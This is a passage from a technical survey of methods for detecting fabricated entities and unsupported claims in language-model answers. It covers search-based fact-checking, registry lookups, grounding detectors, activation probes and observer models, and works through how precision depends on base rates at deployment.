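| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |

At SAFE's price, a service that gave a million long answers a day would spend about $490,000 a day on checking. Running the searches in parallel could reduce the delay but not the cost. SAFE makes five searches for every fact, and many of them return the same pages. An alternative called BAFE makes one search per fact, trying Wikipedia first and using Google only if necessary. It was more than seven times cheaper and four times faster than SAFE, and more accurate. Google's short excerpts often lack context, so additional searches can mislead the checker as well as waste money.

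Most later systems save time by doing less work for each claim. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two of them. VeriFastScore uses a trained 8-billion-parameter model to extract and judge all the claims in roughly one pass, after the software gathers the evidence. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and searches only for those that a model can't already judge with confidence, though it then reads longer passages than SAFE does. *EAVer* (September 2026) groups related claims and stores the evidence it finds, so ten claims about one court case don't have to trigger ten searches. Like FaStFact, it uses its confidence to decide whether a claim needs a search.

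If the checking model skips searches when its confidence is high, it can miss fabrications, because it may make the same error as the model that wrote the answer. An operator could reduce this risk by always searching for high-stakes items such as legal cases and doses.

Search is no longer the main source of delay. *SAGE* (2025), which checks short answers, takes about 27 seconds and costs $0.0043 per answer. Its ten calls to a language model take about 23 of those seconds, and its three searches take only about 3. Faster models would therefore save more time than a faster search engine. The search engine still affects the quality of the results. On one set of questions, SAGE scored 0.91 with one search engine and 0.70 with another.

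Even a check that takes 27 seconds comes too late for a user who is reading the answer as it appears, so claim checking is better suited to reviewing text before someone files a brief or publishes an article.

### Looking up references, cases and packages

A detector can check some kinds of entities against a registry that lists almost all of them, instead of using a search engine. Crossref lists scholarly articles and their permanent identifiers (DOIs), CourtListener is a free database of American court decisions, and PyPI and npm list Python and JavaScript packages. A lookup usually takes well under a second and doesn't require a language model to judge the result.

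The software first has to find the references in the answer and put them in a standard form. A legal citation such as "372 U.S. 335" gives the volume and page where Gideon v. Wainwright begins, so one query can confirm both the location and the name. An invented case often includes a volume and page too. If a different case begins there, the mismatch is stronger evidence of fabrication than an empty result, because an incomplete database can also return nothing for a real case.

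References to articles need more careful matching. A model may give a real title with the wrong year, or combine one paper's authors with another's title. Comparing every field of the record with the answer catches these errors, which a title search alone would miss. The operator must also decide how close a match must be. A strict rule flags real articles whenever the model drops a subtitle or misspells a name, while a loose rule accepts invented titles that resemble real ones.

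Package names need an exact match, since a difference of one letter can install different software. But an attacker may already have registered a name the model invented, so the check should also flag packages that are new or have few users. For important projects, a company can allow only packages on an approved list.

Unlike the uncertainty signals, lookup can detect invented names that a model repeats with confidence. But it misses real entities that are misused, such as Mapp v. Ohio, so it can't verify a brief on its own.

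### Checking an answer against supplied documents

When an assistant has retrieved documents or called a tool, the evidence is already in the prompt, so a detector doesn't have to search for it. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system of this type that handled live traffic. It uses a decision tree to combine the results of three detectors. One finds named entities, but only of certain fixed types. Another checks whether one text follows from another, but only for a whole sentence or summary. The third, trained to mark suspicious tokens, can highlight a false span of any type.

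vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, released a faster system called HaluGate in December 2025. It consists of three small models that run on an ordinary processor:

1. **Sentinel** decides whether the user's prompt calls for facts at all. A request for a poem skips the remaining steps. This takes about 12 milliseconds, and the model classified 96.4% of its validation prompts correctly.
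2. **Detector** reads the supplied evidence, the question and the answer, and marks each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. This typically takes 45 milliseconds.
3. **Explainer** compares each marked span with the evidence and decides whether the evidence contradicts it, supports it or doesn't settle the matter. This takes about 18 milliseconds and removes some false alarms.

In vLLM's example, a tool reports that the Eiffel Tower dates from 1887–1889 and is 330 metres high, but the assistant gives 1950 and 500 metres. Detector marks both figures, and Explainer labels them as contradictions.

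The whole process adds a median delay of 76 milliseconds, and no more than 162 milliseconds for 99% of requests. That is negligible next to the several seconds a model takes to answer. But by vLLM's figures, Detector alone takes about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens of evidence and 365 for 16,000, so the delay would be longer than usual for an assistant that retrieves many pages.

Accuracy is the larger concern. Detector alone has an F1 of 59% on hallucinated tokens. It misses nearly half of them, and about a third of its flags are wrong. Explainer can remove wrong flags, but it examines only the spans Detector marked, so the complete system presumably still misses nearly half of the hallucinated tokens. vLLM doesn't give an F1 for all three steps together.

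HaluGate also can't check an answer given without a source. If a model states from memory that Einstein was born in 1900, HaluGate has nothing to compare the year with, so it marks the answer as unverified. This is more accurate than letting the answer pass as correct, but every factual answer the model gives from memory would get the same mark, whether true or false, so users would soon learn to ignore it.

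A more recent system, from June 2026, marks unsupported tokens more accurately. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, start from the idea that a document should affect how a model processes the words that depend on it. They run a separate open model over the finished answer twice, once with the documents in the prompt and once without. For each token they subtract one set of activations from the other:

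Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with documents) − hᵢ(without documents)

CORTEX therefore uses activations from a different model than the one that wrote the answer, so it also works on models a company can access only over the internet.

The difference can be misleading when a fact has already appeared in the answer, because a later mention may depend on the earlier one instead of directly on the document. CORTEX therefore also subtracts the average change at earlier answer tokens, weighted by the current token's attention to each. A small classifier turns both differences into a score, and a final step smooths the scores across neighbouring tokens.

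On human-labeled answers from RAGTruth, CORTEX had token-level AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 with three open models, compared with 0.89 to 0.91 for the best earlier method. The gap was wider in average precision, at 0.55 to 0.59 against 0.42 to 0.46. Average precision matters more here because only about 5% of the tokens are unsupported. CORTEX performed roughly as well as the best alternatives at detecting whether an answer contained any hallucination.

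The smoothing may be a poor fit for fabricated entities. It assumes that each token has a 99.3% chance of having the same status as the next, which implies stretches of about 140 tokens on average. A false name of five tokens in an otherwise correct passage therefore needs a raw score of about 0.88 on every token to end up above 0.5, and a single-token false year would need a score above 0.9999. The setting suits RAGTruth, where people often marked long passages, but a developer who wants to catch single names and dates would probably do better with a lower probability. Smoothing also uses the text after each token, so CORTEX can't give its final scores until the answer is complete.

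Furumai and colleagues don't intend CORTEX for answers that a model gives from memory, and HaluGate has the same limit. Both would accept a false statement if the supplied document contained the same error. Giving the assistant search makes such detectors useful for more questions, but only to the extent that the retrieved pages are right.

### Comparing the methods

When a user asks a question without supplying a document, token probabilities and registry lookups are fast enough to warn the user while the model is still answering. Lookups can detect an invented entity only if it is of a kind that registries list, and token probabilities are considerably less accurate on long answers than probes on the model's activations. The methods that use outside evidence complement each other because each works on a different kind of error.

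| Method | Needs | Cost and delay | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy and perplexity | Token probabilities | Almost none | Names that were improbable when the model chose them | Confident errors; also flags many correct names |
| Semantic entropy | About ten samples per question or entity | Ten extra generations, plus comparisons | Inventions that change between samples | Errors that the model repeats |
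| SelfCheckGPT | Several new versions of the answer | Several times the cost of the answer | Sentences that the new versions don't support | Errors that the model repeats |
| Asking the model | One follow-up question per sentence | One short reply per sentence | Many errors in short answers | Many errors in long answers |
| Claim checking with search | A search engine and a capable model | $0.49 and 29 minutes per answer for SAFE; much less for newer systems | False claims, including relational errors | Claims with little evidence online |
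| Registry lookup | A nearly complete registry | Usually under a second | Invented cases, references and packages | Misused entities, and most dates and quantities |
| HaluGate | Supplied documents or tool results | Usually 76 to 162 milliseconds | Some conflicts with the source | Nearly half of hallucinated tokens; all errors in answers without a source |
| CORTEX | Supplied documents and a separate open model | Two passes over the finished answer | Passages that the source doesn't support | Errors in the source; probably some isolated names and dates |

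## Training a probe on the model's activations

A company that runs its own model can score every token from the activations, without extra samples or searches. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe to do this. Their simplest version takes the activations from one layer and computes

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here *hᵢ* is the list of activations at token *i*, *w* is a list of learned weights of the same length, and *b* is a learned constant. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12.

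Running the probe adds little computation. Each layer of Llama 3.3 70B outputs 8,192 numbers per token, so scoring a token takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations, while generating it takes roughly 140 billion.

The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B and layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Other research suggests that the exact layer isn't critical. The probes in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, which look for departures from a supplied text, came within 5% of their best performance as early as layer 4. Gupta and Buscaldi used a formula to pick the most informative layers, then found that a random set worked at least as well for locating where a hallucination starts. They tried only one random set, so this is weak evidence that the signal is spread across many layers.

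### Scoring tokens first, then spans

Training finds values of *w* and *b* that minimize a *loss*, a measure of how wrong the scores are. For one token, the loss is −ln p if the token is labeled as part of a fabricated entity, and −ln(1 − p) otherwise. Confident mistakes therefore produce a large loss. For example, a score of 0.05 on a fabricated token gives a loss of 3.00, while a score of 0.80 gives 0.22.

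The difficulty is that a label covers a whole span, and the error may be in only part of it. Suppose an answer gives the wrong birth year, the label marks "born in 2002" as fabricated, and the model's vocabulary splits the phrase into four tokens:

| Token | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| born | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| in | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 02 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Sum | | 8.52 |

A user would want these scores, which are low on the harmless words and high on the digits that make the year wrong. But the summed loss is about 8.5, nearly all of it from the first three tokens. Training on this loss would push hardest to raise the scores of "born" and "in". These words also appear in correct spans, where training lowers their scores, so the probe gets contradictory training signals for words unrelated to the error.

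Obeso and colleagues therefore added a second loss that depends only on the highest score in the span. For the fabricated span "born in 2002", the highest score is 0.80, so the loss is −ln 0.80, or 0.22, and the probe has little left to correct. If the year were right, the same scores would give a loss of −ln(1 − 0.80), or 1.61, because one high score is enough to flag a correct entity. The span loss is low when a fabricated span has at least one high score or a correct span has only low scores. The probe is later evaluated the same way, with each entity's final score being the highest among its tokens.

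The full loss combines the two:

loss = (1 − ω) × Σ αᵢ × (loss of token i) + ω × Σ (loss of the highest score in span s)

The first sum covers every token in the answer and the second covers every labelled span. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. Starting with the span loss would work poorly, because an untrained probe's highest score falls on a more or less random token and only that token's score would be adjusted. The token loss adjusts the scores of all the tokens at once, so the probe first learns to roughly distinguish fabricated tokens from the rest, and the span loss then refines that distinction.

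The factor αᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled span and 1 for all others, which count as correct. Without it, ordinary text would dominate. In an 800-token answer with 14 labelled spans of 5 tokens each, the spans contain 70 tokens, or 9% of the answer, but 49% of the total weight.

Once ω reaches 1, the loss includes only the labelled spans, so low scores on other text depend on what the probe learned earlier in training. This matters in a deployed system, where no labels show which tokens belong to entities. If the system flags every token that scores above a threshold, it can raise false alarms on ordinary words, which the published scores don't count. Prasad and colleagues train one probe to find entities and another to classify them, rather than relying on one score for both.

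### LoRA probes and the penalty on changing the model

A linear probe can use only the information that the model happens to make available in a simple form. A LoRA probe changes the model itself, so that its activations separate fabricated from correct entities more clearly. For a weight matrix *W* inside the model, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*. Obeso and colleagues put adapters in all the layers before the probe and train them together with *w* and *b*. The model's original weights don't change.

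Those layers also determine the model's next token, so the adapters can alter its answers. To limit this, the researchers add a penalty:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × penalty

They tried two penalties. One is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which rewards the adapted model for predicting text well. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's:

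KL = Σ p_new(v) ln [p_new(v) / p_old(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The KL divergence is zero if each token has the same probability under both models. It is the more direct penalty because a model can get better at predicting the training text while its answers to other questions change.

The researchers measured the side effects on Llama 3.1 8B in three ways. They computed the KL divergence on general prompts, ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and had GPT-4.1 compare the adapted model's replies with the original model's and pick the better ones:

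| Probe | AUC on LongFact | KL divergence | MMLU | Replies preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.854 | 0 | 70.9% | 50% (same model) |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.894 | 0.105 | 63.4% | 35.9% |
| LoRA, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.050 | 67.4% | 34.4% |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.890 | 0.005 | 71.2% | 52.8% |

Without a penalty, the adapters raise the AUC by 0.04 and make the model noticeably worse at everything else. The KL penalty keeps about 90% of the gain in detection and removes the measurable damage. The slightly higher scores in the last row probably don't mean that the model improved. The difference on MMLU is within the margin of error. With the KL penalty at 0.9999, which should leave the model almost unchanged, the preference rate was 46.3%, so differences of a few points in that rate mean little.

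Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL penalty for practical use, but most of their published LoRA results come from the version with the weak language-modelling penalty. Those results are still valid because the original model wrote the test answers and the adapted model only scored them. However, an operator can't have exactly that detector and an undamaged assistant in a single model. The operator could use the KL version, which lowers AUC by about 0.004 on the smaller model, or keep the original model for writing and run the adapted copy alongside it, which would roughly double the computation.

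Some side effects looked useful. When the researchers attached the probe to the last layer and used the weak penalty, the model sometimes became more cautious without being instructed to. In one example, the original Llama 3.3 70B confidently named the wrong referee, while the adapted version also gave a wrong name but added that it couldn't confirm it. In another, the original described lithium as generally compatible with breastfeeding, while the adapted version advised caution. These few examples were hand-picked, and the researchers saw the effect only with probes on the last layer.

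### Results on long answers, medical questions and mathematics

For the two Llama models, the training set combined about 25,000 labelled answers from five models, including 3,000 short answers to trivia questions. Obeso and colleagues then tested the probes on new answers. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with recall at a false positive rate of 10% in brackets:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
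|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 (40%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

On long answers, the linear probe is far better than semantic entropy and takes almost no compute to run. The LoRA probe improves on the linear probe by a smaller margin. Both gaps are large enough to remain even if the labels are quite noisy, though label noise makes the absolute figures uncertain.

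HealthBench is the more demanding of the two tests on long answers, because the training set contained none of its prompts. The probes did as well there as on LongFact, while every measure of uncertainty did worse. The training prompts did include medical topics, but HealthBench's questions came from simulated conversations with patients and doctors and didn't ask for as many names and dates as possible.

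MATH is further from the training data. A solution to a mathematics problem contains few entities, so the researchers used the highest token score in the solution to predict whether the final answer was wrong. The probes had AUCs of 0.86 and 0.88 even though their training labels concerned facts. They may detect something broader than false names, such as the model's uncertainty. Solution length could also explain the result, because hard problems need longer solutions, which have more tokens that might score high. But length can't be the whole explanation, because token entropy, scored in the same way, had an AUC of only 0.69.

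On short answers, a linear probe doesn't always beat simpler measures. On TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy had an AUC of 0.938, compared with 0.918 for the linear probe and 0.965 for the LoRA probe. A trivia question usually has one right answer, so the film-list problem rarely arises and spread-out probabilities are a fairly good sign that the model doesn't know the answer. Token entropy is therefore a good first method to try for an assistant that only answers short questions, since it needs no labelled training data.

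On LongFact and HealthBench, the LoRA probes for both Llama models detected between 68% and 72% of the labelled fabrications while wrongly flagging 10% of correct entities. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for production use, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

### From short answers to long ones, and between tasks

Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, because each has one entity to check and existing question sets supply the right answer. Obeso and colleagues tested whether linear probes trained on short answers also work on long ones, using Llama 3.1 8B. These probes had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however many short examples they were trained on. Probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of the short-answer probes when tested on short answers.

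Part of the reason may be that trivia answers lack much of the variety in long text. A probe trained only on them gets no examples of the fifth date in a paragraph, or of a reference that follows three correct ones. Whatever the cause, good results on trivia questions are weak evidence that a detector will work on a legal memo.

The earlier probes in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* transferred even less well. They did badly when their training and test data came from different tasks, and when they were trained on errors that people had edited into correct text but tested on errors that a model made by itself. Planting errors would be an easy way to produce training data, since the developer knows where they are, but a probe trained this way may learn to detect the editing rather than the errors.

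The probes for entities seem to transfer better because their training prompts cover many subjects and the errors are the models' own. The amount of data matters less. LoRA probes for three further models, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B, still had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89 on LongFact with only 2,000 labelled long answers per model. A developer could probably get a usable first probe for a new model from that much data.

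### Transfer between models

A probe trained on one model can't be used directly on another, because each model arranges its activations differently. But a model with its own probe can score text that another model wrote. Obeso and colleagues did this with LoRA probes on all five models. In most pairs, the AUC was within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC for a model scoring its own text.

Detection is only slightly worse when a different model reads the finished text, which suggests that the probe mostly responds to whether the name fits what the reading model has learned. If the probe mainly detected the writing model's uncertainty while generating a name, the loss should be much larger. Obeso and colleagues describe what the probe detects as model-independent features of factuality. Another possible explanation is that the five models learned from similar text, so they learned and missed roughly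 the same facts.

Probes on larger models were better at detecting fabrications in every model's text, although larger models also had larger adapters, which may explain part of the gain. Every probe did worse on text from larger models. A small model may have no record of an obscure fact that a large one states correctly, so the probe may mistake the fact for a fabrication. This problem would be worse if a small open model had to check answers from a current frontier model, which knows far more than any of the five models in the test.

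A developer can also train a probe on another model's answers. The probe on Mistral Small 24B did almost as well when trained on answers from Llama 3.1 8B as on Mistral's own, and the AUCs differed by at most 0.02. Labelling is the most expensive step, so starting with the labelled answers that the researchers have released can save a lot of money.

### Transfer between languages

All of these tests were essentially in English, and Obeso and colleagues removed the non-English conversations from HealthBench. The evidence about other languages comes from detectors that judge whole answers to short questions, so it is only indirectly relevant to detecting fabricated entities.

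Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, used 772 questions from TruthfulQA, a set that tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, in English and in Arabic translation. They trained small neural networks on a summary of six models' activations, attention and token probabilities. These are the AUCs on Arabic answers for detectors trained on each language:

| Model | Trained on Arabic | Trained on English |
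|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

The English detector worked as well as the Arabic one for Phi-4-mini, but for SILMA-9B it was worse than guessing, tending to give correct answers higher risk scores than wrong ones. Transfer was worst for the two models specialised for Arabic. Alansari and colleagues suggest that multilingual models have more similar internal representations of the two languages. With only 193 test questions, small differences in the table mean little, but the range from 0.43 to 0.78 is too wide to be chance.

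Arabic token probabilities are systematically lower than English ones, so the researchers rescaled each language's measurements separately before testing the detectors. A detector might do worse without this step, but an operator could do the same rescaling with unlabelled Arabic answers.

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) translated two English question sets into French, Bangla and Amharic. On one set, with Mistral 7B, the AUC fell from 0.98 in English to 0.96 in French, 0.89 in Bangla and 0.79 in Amharic. This order matches how much text the model probably learned from in each language. If the model knows little in Amharic, its activations contain little information about whether an Amharic statement is true.

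These figures are weaker evidence of transfer across languages than they look, because it is unclear from the method description whether the detector was trained only on English. The figures may also be inflated. In the second question set, every correct answer was the official one and every wrong answer came from a small Gemma model, so a detector could score well by recognising model-written text, without any information about the facts.

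A probe that works in English could be useless or misleading in another language, and a developer could not tell this from its English scores. It is safest to test the probe separately in each language that users write in, using labelled answers that the model gave in that language.

### Scoring claims from activations

Entity probes are fast because they don't need a complete statement. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, score claims instead, which is slower. Shin (2026) describes the steps in seminar slides on the method. A second language model splits the finished answer into claims. An encoder, which can be the model that wrote the answer or a smaller one, then processes each claim, and a probe converts the resulting activations into a score. An automatic fact-checker supplies the training labels,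 but the finished detector doesn't need it.

Han and colleagues tested probes on open models with up to 405 billion parameters, far larger than those in the work on entities. The probes performed about as well as methods that sample the answer many times, while using up to 100 times less computation. This is good evidence that the signal persists in models up to that size.

A claim probe can in principle catch relational errors such as "Justice Hugo Black dissented in Gideon". It might not give that claim a high score, though, because the model probably associates Black strongly with the case and may treat the statement as plausible. A claim probe also adds delay, because another model has to rewrite the answer first.

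### Nonlinear probes and probes on several layers

A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it can't learn, for example, that one pattern is a sign of fabrication only when another is absent. Liang and Wang replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network of several layers and left the model itself unchanged. They also changed the loss to put more weight on tokens that the probe gets wrong and to discourage high scores across long stretches of text. They used an automatic search to choose which of the model's layers to read.

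On LongFact answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the AUC rose from 0.902 with a linear probe to 0.953 with the neural network. This would be a larger improvement than LoRA gives, with no risk to the model's behaviour. But recall at a false positive rate of 10% rose only from 68.9% to 70.2%. The two results are hard to reconcile, because both can be right only if the neural network's recall jumps from 70% to an average of at least 98% across all higher false positive rates. For both probes, the results table also lists the same four-digit figures for accuracy as for AUC, so one of the columns is probably a mistake.

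The recall figures better reflect what a user would notice, and they suggest that the extra complexity helps very little. The two uncertainty measures in the same test had AUCs of 0.46 and 0.51, no better than guessing, although Obeso and colleagues found AUCs of 0.71 to 0.76 for the same measures on LongFact answers from Llama models. The scoring procedures may therefore differ, so comparing the two papers' AUCs directly would be unreliable.

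*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) combines activations from several layers into a running risk score. In its example, the score jumps near "Zurich" in the sentence "The capital of France is Zurich." On average, the score crossed its threshold within 1.2 tokens of the start of a factual error, which is early enough to stop the model before it elaborates on the error. For fabricated entities, precision was 71.8% and recall was 68.4%. Precision would be lower in text with fewer fabrications.

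Combining layers raised the AUC on two question sets to 0.755 and 0.746, from 0.661 and 0.642 for the better of two single-layer probes. Semantic entropy from five samples came close, at 0.741 and 0.728, so the method's main advantage over semantic entropy is speed, since it needs only the answer that the model is already writing.

### Observer models for closed systems

A company that receives only an assistant's text can still use a probe by running a second, open model as an *observer*. The observer processes the assistant's answer as if it had generated that answer, and a probe is applied to the observer's activations. The tests of transfer between models described above are in effect tests of observers. They are the most relevant ones for fabricated entities because they score individual entities against world knowledge. Han and colleagues also found that probes on smaller open models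 worked on other models' text.

An observer requires running another model, but it can still keep up with a live answer because it only processes the text and can score each token as soon as it receives it. The weaker results on text from larger models suggest that the observer's knowledge limits what it can detect.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, built an observer that checks whether a response agrees with supplied documents. The observer processes the documents, the question and the finished response. The software averages the activations from a middle layer over the response's tokens, compresses the average to 512 numbers and applies a linear probe to the result. The compression is meant to keep the probe from memorising its 15,090 training responses.

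The responses came from six models, including GPT-4. The AUC for whole responses ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 across four observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On a data-centre processor, the smallest observer took about 60 milliseconds per response and the largest about 200. Leaving one of the six models' responses out of the training data lowered the AUC for those responses by about 0.02 at most. An operator could therefore expect the probe to keep working when the provider updates the assistant, as long as the new model's errors aren't too different.

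Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer directly whether the response contained anything the documents didn't support, and the AUCs fell to between 0.42 and 0.73. The activations evidently contained information missing from the observers' answers. Other researchers have also had poor results from asking models to judge their own long answers. Averaging the probe's score with a text-only detector's raised the AUC to 0.924, so the two make partly different mistakes.

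The probe depends on the exact number format of the observer's calculations, and an accidental mismatch during development lowered AUC by 0.02 to 0.16. An operator who compresses the observer to save memory should therefore retrain or at least retest the probe. The default threshold suited data in which 35% of responses contained a hallucination, but for the two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of their responses, the F1 score at that threshold was about 0.40, compared with roughly 0.75 overall.

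An observer may not need to be as capable as the model it checks. Gupta and Buscaldi used SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, to find the first token of each hallucination in answers from Mistral 7B. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing would score 0.005. The best result with SmolLM2 was 0.242, slightly better than 0.221 with Mistral's own activations. But Mistral's activations did better with two of the five types of classifier, the test contained only 57 such tokens, and the researchers trained each classifier only once. The result justifies little more than trying a small observer before a larger one.

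*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) computes 33 measurements for each word instead of using activations. Most describe the text, such as whether the word appears in the source document and how many new words have appeared in a row. Others come from a model that checks whether sentences contradict the document, and from a small language model that measures how surprising each word is. A network then processes the whole sequence in both directions, so strong evidence at one word can raise the scores of neighbouring words.

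Using each word's neighbours raised the word-level AUC on RAGTruth to 0.840, from 0.730 for a classifier that scored each word separately. The detector lost less than 4% of its AUC on text from models that weren't in its training data. CORTEX reached a higher token-level AUC of 0.92 to 0.94 on the same data set, though the two tests differ in some details.

Itkin's detector would be of little use for answers given from memory, because there is no source document to compare them with. The detector had an AUC of 0.832 with measurements of the text alone, so almost all of its performance comes from features such as overlap with the source document. For a closed assistant that answers from memory, an observer with a probe trained on labelled entities is the closest substitute for access to the assistant's activations.

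## Judging whether a detector is good enough to deploy

Users see only a detector's flags, and whether most of those are right depends as much on how often the model fabricates as on the detector. The best probes have an AUC of about 0.90 on long answers, but that alone doesn't show that they are ready to deploy.

Suppose an answer contains 60 entities, and the detector has a recall of 70% at a false positive rate of 10%, about what LoRA probes achieve on long answers. These are the expected numbers at two base rates:

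| | 10% fabricated | 2% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated entities | 6 | 1.2 |
| Correct entities | 54 | 58.8 |
| Fabricated entities flagged | 4.2 | 0.84 |
| Correct entities flagged | 5.4 | 5.88 |
| Precision | 44% | 12.5% |

If 10% of entities are fabricated, slightly more than half of the detector's flags are wrong. If 2% are fabricated, seven out of eight of the same detector's flags are wrong. Both base rates are illustrative, because the real rate in ordinary conversations is unknown.

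The calculation is simpler as a ratio, where *b* is the base rate:

right flags ÷ wrong flags = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [recall ÷ false positive rate]

The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that an answer contains a fabricated entity, multiplied by the ratio of the detector's recall to its false positive rate. That ratio is 7 here. The odds of fabrication are 1/9 at a base rate of 10% and 1/49 at a base rate of 2%. For half the flags to be correct at 2%, recall would have to be 49 times the false positive rate.

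A stricter threshold raises this ratio but misses more fabrications. The table shows how quickly recall falls, assuming that the scores of correct and fabricated entities follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.90. Recall at a false positive rate of 10% is then 70%, as in the example. The last column also assumes that false alarms are independent.

| False positive rate | Recall | Precision, 10% fabricated | Precision, 2% fabricated | Answers with a false flag, 2% fabricated |
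|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 44% | 12.5% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 57% | 56% | 19% | 95% |
| 1% | 30% | 77% | 38% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 92% | 67% | 6% |

At a base rate of 2%, a threshold strict enough that two-thirds of flags are correct misses nine out of ten fabrications. A real detector's curve will differ, but this trade-off is typical.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. At the loosest threshold and a base rate of 2%, a lawyer who looks up only the flagged names checks about 7 of the 60 and finds 70% of the fabrications. Checking seven names at random would find about 11% of them. But the same detector would be intolerable in a system that refused to answer whenever a name was flagged.

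### Test sets that give away the answer

These calculations assume that recall and the false positive rate will be the same in real use as in the test. They may not be, because a test set can contain clues that real answers lack. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on Llama 3.3 70B using six data sets. In four of these, the prompt contains a correct answer and a hallucinated one, both written in advance, so a method can score well by detecting differences in wording.

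To measure how much the wording alone reveals, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control that compares only the words of the two answers and uses nothing from inside the model. Its AUC was 0.98 on HaluEval, a set of general questions, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. When they reran their own probe, DRIFT, on HaluEval with answers the model wrote itself, its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

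Other methods did badly even with the clues. Five published detectors that use activations (MIND, HaloScope, ACT, HalluShift and semantic entropy probes) scored between 0.43 and 0.56 on five of the six data sets, and between 0.31 and 0.67 on the sixth, HaluBench.

The consistent exceptions were probes trained on labelled answers. SAPLMA, a simple linear probe from 2023, and DRIFT, which compares activations between layers, each had an AUC of 0.91 on HaluBench and averaged 0.88 on it across twelve open models. This is encouraging for entity detection because Obeso and colleagues trained probes of the same general kind.

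In *PARALLAX*, the wording control is supposed to be at chance on HaluBench, but it scores 0.77 in the results table, so wording may explain part of the probes' 0.91. The control also uses the text of the correct answer, which no deployed detector has. A high control score therefore shows that a clue exists, but not that a particular method relied on it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also rewrote some of the published methods, which may have lowered those methods' scores.

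The RAGTruth results are the least convincing. In the text, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57, but the table lists one at 0.78. The text also describes the data set as unsolved for detectors that use activations, although CORTEX, which uses them, did far better on it. The drop from 0.96 to 0.62 on HaluEval is stronger evidence because the detector and the questions stayed the same.

LongFact++ avoids the main problem because the models wrote their own answers and the labels were added afterwards. A detector could still benefit from differences between entity types, for instance if dates were usually right and references usually wrong, but this can't explain most of the performance because Obeso and colleagues found similar AUCs within each type. Length and position in the answer could also help it predict the labels. A developer can easily check this by training a classifier on those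 features alone and comparing its performance with the probe's.

### When the signal runs backwards

A misleading training set can reverse a detector's rankings as well as inflate its score. Hussain and Kantarcioglu warn that a probe trained on answers the model didn't write can, in real use, give correct answers higher risk scores than incorrect ones. They spend only one sentence on this warning, but their transfer tests give it some support. A DRIFT probe trained on the medical questions had an AUC of 0.33 on HaluBench, and one trained on the legal questions had 0.35. An AUC of 0.33 means that a correct answer gets a higher risk score than an incorrect one about two times in three.

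For example, suppose the correct answers in a training set are long and the invented ones are short. The probe learns to flag short answers. If the deployed model's correct answers are short and its invented ones are long, the probe will flag mostly correct answers.

Inversion isn't inevitable, since the probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.73 on HaluBench. Pre-written answers can't be its only cause, because the probe trained on RAGTruth, whose answers came from models working normally, scored 0.31. Obeso and colleagues also trained a probe for Mistral on Llama's answers with almost no loss in performance. Inversion probably depends on whether the true and false training examples differ in some way other than truth.

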